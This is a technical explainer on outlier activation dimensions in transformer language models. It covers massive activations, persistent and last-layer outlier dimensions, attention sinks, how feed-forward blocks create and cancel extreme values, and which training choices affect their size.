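# Outlier activation dimensions in language models: what they do and what suppressing them breaks

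## What are outlier dimensions, and what kinds are there?

A language model internally represents each piece of text as a list of several thousand numbers. An outlier dimension is a position in that list where the values are far larger than at most other positions. Most of the numbers are near zero, but a few can reach the hundreds or thousands. Engineers first studied these large values closely because they made models hard to compress. Later experiments showed that many models depend on them to predict text at all.

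The word "outlier" covers at least three different phenomena in this literature. They occur in different places, and researchers find them with different tests.

### How a language model processes text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers or close relatives, built as a stack of similar layers. LLaMA2-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which much of the research on outliers uses, has 32 layers. For every token it keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The value of that vector at one point in the stack is a hidden state. Each of its 4,096 coordinates is a dimension (papers also write "channel" or "feature dimension"), and the number at one dimension for one token is an activation.

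Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives one score per key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The block's output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, this is

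$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Much of the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high attention despite carrying little information.

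The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither block replaces the residual stream. Each adds its output to it. In the usual design, called pre-norm, the two steps for a hidden state $h$ are

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

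Norm is short for normalisation. Each block reads a copy of the hidden state that has been rescaled to a standard size, then adds its output to the unscaled original. Because nothing between the layers rescales the original, a very large number stays there until a later block adds a number of opposite sign.

Many current models use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ dimensions and a learned gain $g_i$ for each dimension, it computes

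$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}\,g_i, \qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}$$

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned bias at the end. Both methods divide every dimension by the same number, so a single extreme value changes all the others in the normalised copy. If one of 4,096 dimensions holds the value 2,600, the root mean square is at least 2,600/√4,096, or about 41, and an ordinary activation of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.005 before the gain is applied.

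After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Experiments on outliers often use two measures of model quality, perplexity and calibration. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gave to the actual next tokens. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among five tokens. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

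### Massive activations

The most extreme values occur in a few individual activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and plotted the size of every activation in a middle layer. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations stood out. These were all in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and they occurred at only two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. In the paper's tabulated example, the four magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the tenth-largest activation was 45.7 and the median was about 0.2.

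Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if it meets two conditions:

- its magnitude is above 100
- its magnitude is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output.

The paper describes this definition as loose, and its thresholds are round numbers that fitted the models examined. The second condition compares a value with the median because models differ in their general scale. A value of 150 is remarkable if the median is 0.1 but ordinary if the median is 50.

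Massive activations are also nearly constant across inputs. Over 100 long text sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the mean's size. The activation at a position that ranks in the top 1% by average size had a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so its value depended mostly on the text. A value that varies so little between texts, as massive activations do, can carry little information about the text. Sun and colleagues interpret massive activations as fixed bias terms, which are constants the model adds regardless of the input.

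The dimensions and tokens where massive activations occur vary by model. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they occur in dimensions 2070 and 3398, at the first token, punctuation, and some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". The largest reach about 7,000 in Mixtral-8x7B and exceed 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. Fine-tuning for chat mostly left the positions and sizes of massive activations unchanged, although in Mixtral they disappeared from line breaks.

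### Persistent outlier dimensions

Two years earlier, *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) had described dimensions that are large at most tokens. The researchers wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory needed. Their basic method rounds every activation to a whole number between −127 and 127. The largest activation in each group sets the scale, so one very large value makes most of the small values round to zero. The method worked up to a certain model size but failed above it.

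Dettmers and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier feature if it has a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the tokens. They chose all three thresholds by experiment. They set the magnitude threshold at 6.0 because perplexity stopped getting worse when they used 16-bit precision for every dimension that reached it. They set the other two so that the test would find exactly one outlier in their smallest model, which had 125 million parameters. The next most common candidate in that model appeared in only one layer, which left a clear gap between the two. These thresholds are sensible for a compression method, but they do not mark a natural boundary, and 6.0 may not suit a model with a different general scale.

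In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, about 150,000 activations in a sequence of 2,048 tokens qualified as outliers, all of them in six dimensions. No model up to 13 billion parameters had more than seven outlier dimensions. Values in these dimensions were up to about 20 times those in other dimensions, far below the ratios in the thousands that define a massive activation.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, describe what appears to be the same phenomenon in newer models under the name "residual sink". They average the absolute value of each dimension over all tokens, layers and inputs, sort the dimensions by that average, and plot the largest. A persistent outlier dimension appears as a dark vertical stripe through nearly all tokens. The pattern is easy to see, but because they use no numerical threshold, borderline cases are a matter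 of judgement, and their findings can't be converted directly into counts like those Dettmers and colleagues report.

### Can one dimension be both?

A massive activation is a single value at one token and one dimension, while an outlier feature is a whole dimension, followed across all tokens. To check whether the two coincide, Sun and colleagues applied the older outlier-feature test to the LLaMA2 models, also requiring a dimension to pass on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these was a massive-activation dimension (1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B).

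Dimensions 1415 and 2533 fail the older test because their massive activations occur at only two tokens in a text of 4,096, or about 0.05%, and the test requires 6%. Conversely, a dimension with a value of 10 or 20 at every token is far below the threshold of 100 for massive activations.

One weakness of the comparison is that the two papers measure activations at different points. Dettmers and colleagues found their outliers at the inputs to the attention matrices and the first feed-forward matrix, and in a pre-norm model most of those inputs are normalised copies of the residual stream. Sun and colleagues study the unnormalised residual stream unless they specify otherwise. A cut-off of 6.0 may therefore select different dimensions at the two points. It is still hard to attribute the lack of overlap between the two sets to this difference, because a dimension that is extreme at only two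 tokens would miss the 6% requirement at either point.

This separation holds in LLaMA2 but not in every model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qiu and colleagues found activations above 1,000 at the first token in dimensions 1806 and 1423. Dimension 1423 was also consistently large at most other tokens, so it has a massive activation at one token and is also a persistent outlier dimension. Dimension 1806 had only the massive activation.

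Because of this overlap, setting all of dimension 1423 to zero removes two phenomena at once, and the result cannot show which one mattered. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing dimension 1415 would be much closer to a clean test of massive activations.

### Last-layer outlier dimensions

The third kind appears at the end of the model, in the vector that the unembedding matrix turns into logits. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, fed eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words each from Wikipedia and recorded the last layer's activations at the point where the model predicts the next word. They ranked the activations by absolute value and treated the top 1% as extreme. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median over the passages fell within that 1%, so an outlier dimension is extreme for at least half of the inputs.

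This threshold is relative to each model's scale, and it identified outlier dimensions in every model tested. The number ranged from 4 in OPT-13B to 38 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama 3 8B had 12. The models had between 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions in total. In every model, the outlier dimensions averaged more than eight standard deviations above the mean magnitude.

Most last-layer outlier dimensions are distinct from the persistent ones. Macocco and colleagues traced them back through the layers and found that a majority were not outliers earlier in the same model. They also found no massive activations in the last layer, which is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations shrink over the final few layers. In most of the eight models, the last-layer outlier dimensions directly raise the logits of common words such as "the". Neither of the other two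 kinds of outlier has such a simple link to particular words.

### Which kinds do newer open models have?

The first careful descriptions of these phenomena covered LLaMA2 and models from 2022, and open models have changed a lot since then. Three studies from 2026 cover newer models. Qiu and colleagues examined four large models for both massive activations and persistent outlier dimensions. Chen, Tian and colleagues recorded the largest activations in 24 models from eight families (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*). Su, Sun and colleagues studied models that use ordinary attention in only some of their layers (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*).

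| Model | Massive activations | Persistent outlier dimensions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Yes, in dimensions 1415 and 2533 | Yes, 10 dimensions | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes, in dimensions 1806 and 1423 | Yes, dimension 1423 | Qiu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Qiu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Next | None prominent | Yes, dimension 1572 | Qiu and colleagues |
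| GPT-OSS | Studies disagree | Yes | Qiu and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (two models) | Yes, in both | Not tested | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 (four models) | One of four meets the definition | Not tested | Chen and colleagues |
| Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H, Zamba2 | Spikes present, no threshold applied | Not tested | Su and colleagues |

None of these studies looked for last-layer outlier dimensions, and Macocco and colleagues did not test any of the newer models in the table. It is not yet known whether Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3 has these dimensions.

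Qiu and colleagues found persistent outlier dimensions in all four models they examined, including the two in which they saw no massive activations. One of those two, Qwen3-Next, multiplies the output of its attention blocks by a learned gate, which reduces its reliance on attention sinks. The largest activation in its residual stream was 38.5, far below the threshold of 100 for massive activations, but dimension 1572 had larger activations than any other dimension at token after token. Changing the attention mechanism can evidently remove massive activations while leaving persistent outlier dimensions in place.

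GPT-OSS, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in 2025, has a learned sink built into its attention. Qiu and colleagues report that its ordinary tokens show no extreme values in specific dimensions, which they explain by saying that the learned sink makes massive activations unnecessary. But Chen and colleagues measured an activation of 43,008 in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, about 7,200 times the median at the same token. This easily meets both parts of the definition. The two results are hard to reconcile. Qiu and colleagues averaged over layers for their plots, but averaging should not hide a value that stays high over a long run of layers, as this one did in Chen and colleagues' study. The large value may belong to a persistent dimension, since Chen and colleagues' test requires only one qualifying activation and does not count how many tokens share it. Neither paper reports the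 measurement that would resolve the disagreement, so it remains uncertain whether GPT-OSS has massive activations.

### How large the values now get

The survey by Chen and colleagues is the broadest available. They ran 5,000 text samples (about 19.5 million tokens) through each model and recorded activations in the residual stream and inside the blocks. In the four models they checked, smaller random subsets of the text gave peaks of the same order of magnitude, so the maxima do not come from a few unusual inputs.

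They found massive activations in 20 of the 24 models, using a stricter version of the 2024 definition that requires a value to be more than 1,000 times the median at the same token. The other four models fall short of that ratio. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak of 7,968, three times the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, but the median at that token is 13.9, so the ratio is only about 570. The other three belong to the Qwen3.5 family, whose activations are generally small. Their peaks of 122, 132 and 956 are all above 100, but their ratios are too low.

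The count of 20 may be slightly too high. The paper marks gemma-2-2b and Qwen3.5-27B as passing, but its printed figures for them give ratios of about 59 and 740. Both models may meet the definition at another token or layer that the table does not show. If neither does, the count would be 18, and no Qwen3.5 model would pass.

Peak size varies enormously. The lowest peaks are a little above 100, while the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, from Google, reaches 696,320. Within one family, larger models usually have larger peaks. Across families, size is a poor guide:

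- Peaks rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, while they rose steeply from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.
- Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward sub-networks, peaks at 1,512. Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, peaks at 35,328.
- Instruction tuning left the peak of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model unchanged and lowered that of the 32-billion-parameter one from 30,848 to 22,144.

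Chen and colleagues compared finished models whose training differed in many ways, and they do not claim to have found causes. Their survey does show that a clipping threshold suited to one model can be unsuitable for another. A cut-off of 1,000 would leave three of the four Qwen3.5 models they surveyed untouched, but would remove almost all of the largest value in Gemma 3.

The survey does not test for persistent outlier dimensions, because a maximum does not indicate how many tokens share it. It also covers only open models and texts of at most 4,096 tokens.

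### Hybrid models

Hybrid models are becoming more common. They use linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of compute for long texts. Linear attention needs less compute because it replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size.

In a conventional transformer such as LLaMA2-7B, a massive activation stays at nearly the same value through most of the layers. Su and colleagues found that in hybrid models, where only some layers use full attention, the largest activation at the sink token peaks just before each full-attention layer and falls afterwards. These peaks are isolated spikes when full-attention layers are sparse, but when the layers are more frequent, the value stays high between them, closer to the steady plateau of a conventional transformer. The pattern appeared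 in experimental hybrids with five types of linear attention and in 12 public models with between 1.2 billion and 397 billion parameters.

Those 12 models include members of the Qwen3.5 family, most of which do not meet the 2024 definition. The two findings are compatible because Su and colleagues tracked how the largest value rose and fell across layers, without requiring it to pass 100 or any multiple of the median. A Qwen3.5 model can have clear spikes before its full-attention layers but no activation that qualifies as massive. Measuring these models at a single layer can also mislead, since the same token may look extreme in one layer and unremarkable a few layers later.

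## How does a forward pass create and remove a massive activation?

In most transformers studied, one or two feed-forward blocks near the start of the model create the massive activations, the blocks in the middle barely change them, and a few blocks near the end cancel them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces this sequence in Llama and Qwen models and explains how one block can turn an input of ordinary size into a value in the thousands. The paper's explanation does not cover persistent or last-layer outlier dimensions.

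### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B make 64 blocks, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for feed-forward. The first token's hidden state looks ordinary through the first three blocks. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, then outputs extreme values in a few dimensions, and the model adds them to the residual stream. The paper calls block 4 a step-up block.

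The massive activations stay in the residual stream until a later block cancels them. In the affected dimensions, the blocks in the middle of the model typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, so the total hardly changes. Block 62, the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer, is a step-down block. It adds values about as large as the massive activations but with the opposite sign, which brings the sum back to the normal range.

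| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8 and 10 | 54 and 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70 and 72 |

All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks. Block 55 in Qwen2.5-7B is an attention block, so attention can help cancel the massive activation.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which studies mostly small networks, gives direct evidence that the residual stream carries massive activations from layer to layer. With the residual connections removed, they still emerged in early layers but largely stopped propagating.

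Hybrid models can go through the same three steps within two layers. Su and colleagues tracked one dimension at the sink token of a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid that uses full attention in one layer out of twelve. Layer 11 added the large value. In layer 12, a full-attention layer, later tokens attended heavily to the sink token, and an update of opposite sign removed most of the value.

In 1.3-billion-parameter models of this type, the average level between two spikes was 18% of the smaller spike when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. Su and colleagues suggest that the cancelling update comes later when full attention is more frequent. Their layer-by-layer measurements fit that explanation, although they traced the full sequence at a fixed dimension only in the example above.

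### How one block produces a value in the thousands

The feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models use a design called SwiGLU, which has three matrices instead of two. Two of them, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, each turn the normalised input $h$ into a longer vector of intermediate values. The block applies a function called SiLU to the first vector, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry (written $\odot$), and uses $W_{\text{down}}$ to map the result back to the size of the residual stream:

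$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. The multiplication matters most because both factors grow with the input, so their product can grow with its square.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA2-7B and found that, for the tokens with massive activations, SiLU changed neither the direction nor the length of the gate vector by much. It can therefore be left out as an approximation. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $w_{ki}$ an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$. The output in dimension $k$ is then

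$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h) = h^{\top}U_k h, \qquad U_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,g_i u_i^{\top}$$

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries. Replacing $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^{\top})$ gives the same output. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$ of length 1, so

$$y_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j\cdot h)^2$$

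In the affected dimensions of LLaMA2-7B, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and a single term dominates the sum. RMSNorm also fixes the length of $h$ at $\sqrt{d}$, once the learned gains have been folded into the weight matrices. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the dominant eigenvector $s$, then $s\cdot h=\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ and

$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta$$

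The last line of the paper's own derivation reads $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which leaves out the square.

A small example with invented weights shows the effect. It uses $d=4{,}096$, so $h$ has length 64, and only one intermediate value contributes to the output. That value's gate row and up row both equal $0.5s$, and its weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ is 4, so $\lambda = 4\times0.5\times0.5=1$. The table gives the output with SiLU included.

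| Alignment, cos θ | $s\cdot h$ | Gate input and up value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.2 | 25.6 | 2,621 |
| 0.4 | 25.6 | 12.8 | 655 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 39 |
| 1/64 (typical of a random direction) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| −0.8 | −51.2 | −25.6 | about 0 |

The inputs in all rows have the same length and differ only in direction. Halving the alignment from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the output to a quarter. A token pointing in a random direction produces almost no output, while a well-aligned one produces a value close to the largest in LLaMA2-7B. The quadratic approximation also predicts 2,621 for the last row, but SiLU turns the negative gate input into almost zero, so the real block responds to only one of the two opposite directions.

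The weights of LLaMA2-7B have the structure this explanation requires. The matrices $U_k$ are exceptionally large for the affected dimensions, and only in the step-up and step-down blocks. $W_{\text{down}}$ has a few abnormally large entries for those dimensions, and the matching gate and up rows point in nearly the same direction, as in the example. Disturbing such weights can make a model's performance collapse.

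The affected dimensions also share nearly the same eigenvector $s$. Therefore, a token aligned with $s$ triggers all of them at once, and the ratio between their outputs equals the ratio between their eigenvalues, whatever the token is. This explains why dimensions 1415 and 2533 rise together in LLaMA2-7B.

SwiGLU makes the amplification efficient, but massive activations can form without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the feed-forward design. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU, 3,369 with an older two-matrix design, 688 with a single linear layer in place of the feed-forward block, and 637 with extra attention layers in its place. In the last two models, the values built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

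### Does the derivation hold in other models?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption that SiLU barely changes the gate vector by comparing the vector before and after SiLU for first tokens in six models. If the assumption held, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be close to 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA2-7B, but only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption roughly holds only in LLaMA2-7B, but they give no cut-off, and the values for a DeepSeek model built on Llama were only slightly lower, at 0.92 and 0.77.

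Their alternative derivation does not need the assumption. It fixes every entry of the input except one, $x$, which becomes very large. Each gate input is then roughly $x$ times a weight. SiLU leaves this value almost unchanged where the weight is positive and brings it close to zero where the weight is negative. The up values also grow in proportion to $x$, so the remaining products of gate and up values grow as $x^2$, and the block's output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector that depends only on the weights.

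The two derivations disagree less than they seem to. The similarity scores cover thousands of intermediate values, most of which may contribute little to the massive activation. Quadratic growth requires an open gate only for the few values that feed the affected dimensions. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single intermediate value accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients in Mao and colleagues' formula.

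Mao and colleagues also argue that one input dimension controls the whole process. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is dimension 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 there after normalisation, while its other entries were all below 2 in magnitude. When the researchers fed the block random vectors, moving the largest entry into dimension 894 produced massive activations in the output, but moving it into dimension 0 or 1742 did not. All six models had such a dimension, though in three of them it triggers massive activations when strongly negative.

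Other parts of the first token's input probably help dimension 894 produce the massive activations. Mao and colleagues overwrote the dimension's value at the first token of ordinary sentences. Setting it to −25 removed the massive activations. But the first token still drew about 89% of the next layer's attention at every setting down to −2.5, and its share fell to 46% only at about −7.5. Ordinary tokens have values near zero in this dimension and no massive activations, so if it alone controlled them, setting it to zero should have been enough. The attention share is indirect evidence, since the paper shows the activations themselves only at +25 and −25.

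### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all of its attention weight goes to itself. The output of an attention block for that token is then

$$\text{Attention}(h) = M h$$

where $M$ combines the value and output matrices of all the attention heads and is the same for every text. For any later token, the output also depends on what came before. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this fixed map moves the first token towards the direction $s$ that sets off the step-up block.

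If position causes the spike, almost any token should spike when it comes first. When every vocabulary item was placed first in seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items spiked. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did. The same items rarely spiked at later positions. Most of the items that did not spike in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose starting vectors had hardly changed from their random initial values.

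Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, point to a second difference, the length of the attention output. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length was 0.87 for the first token and 0.59 for the token 64 places later. They explain this with a simple model. Each value vector has length 1 and consists of a part common to all tokens, of size $\alpha$, and a part of its own. With attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the average is

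$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token, the sum of squared attention weights is 1, and so is the squared length. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1. With $\alpha^2=0.5$, the squared length then drops to 0.55 because the individual parts partly cancel when the block averages them.

Peng and colleagues also say that the first token's output keeps a more consistent direction because nothing mixes with it. Their model explains the output's extra length but not this consistency, because in the model averaging removes the parts specific to individual tokens and brings later tokens closer to the common direction.

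Repeated tokens are a good test of this idea. If a text contains the same token hundreds of times in a row, the values that attention averages are nearly all identical, so the result approaches what the token would produce alone in first position. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that the difference between the two results vanishes as the run gets longer. In LLaMA2, the paper shows that the repeated tokens' hidden states grew with the length of the run, approaching the size of the first token's. Setting a few feed-forward neurons to zero shrank the hidden states of both the repeated tokens and the first token, which suggests that the same mechanism enlarges both.

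Peng and colleagues cite an experiment that gives a similar result without repetition. When researchers prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, that token became an attention sink.

Some models find the first token in another way. Many place a special start token before every text, and a model could respond to that token's vector instead of its position. Removing the start token from Llama-3.1-8B left the attention sink almost unchanged from the third layer onwards, but in Mistral-7B the share of attention heads that strongly favoured the first position dropped from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to training in which later tokens could see only a limited window of text, which often excluded the start token.

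The mechanism is different in GPT-2, an older model that adds a learned vector for each position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the model's first-token sink partly to how the first feed-forward block transforms that position vector. Each component of this mechanism is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. The Mistral and GPT-2 results concern attention sinks, which usually accompany massive activations but are not the same thing.

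### Why full stops and line breaks trigger it too

Full stops and line breaks can attend to earlier tokens, but in the first layers they attend mostly to themselves. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to RMSNorm. These tokens' starting vectors point in nearly the same direction as the vector of learned gains, so the gains enlarge them more than other tokens' vectors. Many attention heads then give most of their weight to the token itself, whatever the context. The fixed map $M$ therefore applies approximately to these tokens and moves them towards $s$, as it does the first token.

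In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations. A full stop's preference for itself cannot alone explain this, because every full stop has the same starting vector.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens that become sinks only in the middle of a model, when particular feed-forward blocks turn the tokens' hidden states towards the direction of the first token's hidden state. The larger the vector these blocks produce, the stronger the sink and the more layers it lasts. Tracking only the step-up blocks near the start of the model would miss these tokens.

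### A single layer of emergence

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to one "massive emergence layer" per model and give the normalisation step before the feed-forward block a larger role. In Qwen3-4B, RMSNorm enlarged the first token and the other tokens by similar amounts until layer 7, where its output for the first token became much larger, with a greater share in the dimensions that had the highest learned gains. That layer's feed-forward block then concentrated the vector in a few directions and amplified it sharply.

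Shi and colleagues removed each step from that layer in turn to separate the two effects. Without the RMSNorm step, the massive activation still formed and lasted, but it was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activation, while RMSNorm sets its scale. The second test also shows that other parts of the model can produce large values when that feed-forward block is missing.

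The two accounts' treatments of normalisation differ mainly in how they represent the gains. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the gains into the weight matrices, so a high gain appears in their analysis as a larger $\lambda$ or a different direction $s$. Shi and colleagues measure the gains separately and later use them to choose which dimensions to mask.

The locations mostly agree as well. Shi and colleagues put the emergence layer at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, which correspond to step-up blocks 14 and 8. But Qwen2.5-7B has a second step-up block in layer 5, so "a single layer" is a simplification for that model. It is uncertain where massive activations first emerge in Llama 3.1. Shi and colleagues report layer 6 for the 8-billion-parameter base model and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version, but Peng and colleagues found that the base model's first token already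 had a large hidden state with a nearly fixed direction after two layers. Mao and colleagues also located the source in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1.

The accounts also seem to conflict about the end of the model. Shi and colleagues observed that the first token produces massive activations again in the last two layers, but did not explain why. In Qwen3-8B, the last two layers contain the step-down blocks, 70 and 72. A block cancels a massive activation by outputting an equally large value of opposite sign, so the late activations may be these canceling outputs.

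## When in training do outlier dimensions appear, and what sets their size?

A newly initialised model has no massive activations. They form during training, and the dimensions that carry them can settle within the first few percent of training steps. The activations' final size depends on the optimiser, weight decay, learning rate, length of training and model size. The earliest research concentrated on model size.

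### Model size and training choices

Dettmers and colleagues found a jump in persistent outlier dimensions between models with 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%. Basic 8-bit compression began to fail at the same size.

When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same measurements against perplexity instead of parameter count, the jump disappeared and outliers spread smoothly as perplexity fell. They concluded that size is only one factor, alongside others such as the amount and quality of training data. The jump also comes from comparing EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the two differed in more than size.

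Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested training choices directly. They trained models with the same architecture from scratch, varied a few settings, and measured how much accuracy each model lost when they converted it to 8-bit numbers. At 6 billion parameters, three settings made a clear difference:

- Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, reduced the loss. At a setting of 0.1 the model lost 0.09% of its accuracy, and at 0.001 it lost 1.36%.
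- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, increased the loss.
- The 16-bit number format mattered. Training in fp16, which covers a narrower range of magnitudes than bf16, gave 6.9 times the rounding error in the layer they used as an example.

Under 8-bit compression, a 52-billion-parameter model trained with the best settings lost 0.01% on three tasks where Meta's OPT-66B had lost about 42%. Large models therefore do not inevitably fail when compressed to 8 bits.

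The study by Ahmadian and colleagues is weaker evidence about outlier dimensions themselves, because its main results measure the damage from compression, which outliers can cause, not the number or size of outliers. They also found the 6.0 threshold too high for their models, and adapted versions of the test did not clearly predict which models would compress badly.

### Why particular coordinates stand out

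Little in a transformer's design makes any one dimension of the residual stream special. If every matrix that writes to the stream is followed by a rotation $R$, and every matrix that reads from it is preceded by the reverse rotation $R^{\top}$, the two cancel and the model computes the same function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that a large feature should then lie in an arbitrary direction and spread over many coordinates. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a feature of length 2,600 would have a value of about 41 on a typical coordinate, rather than 2,600 on a single coordinate.

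Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, measured the departure from this expectation with kurtosis. For values $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\text{Kurt}(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis is very sensitive to extreme values because it uses a fourth power. It equals 3 for a normal distribution, which the coordinates of a randomly oriented vector should follow. In a 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis across the residual stream was far above 3, but a random rotation of the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3. Massive activations and persistent outlier dimensions can each raise kurtosis, so this test does not distinguish between them.

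They then tested two possible causes, LayerNorm and rounding. LayerNorm treats coordinates differently because it subtracts the mean and has a separate gain for each dimension. Replacing it with a version that does neither left performance unchanged, and the outliers were as extreme as before or slightly more so. Rounding could matter because adding large and small numbers in the same coordinate loses precision, but rotating a trained model, which mixes large and small features in every coordinate, barely changed its error.

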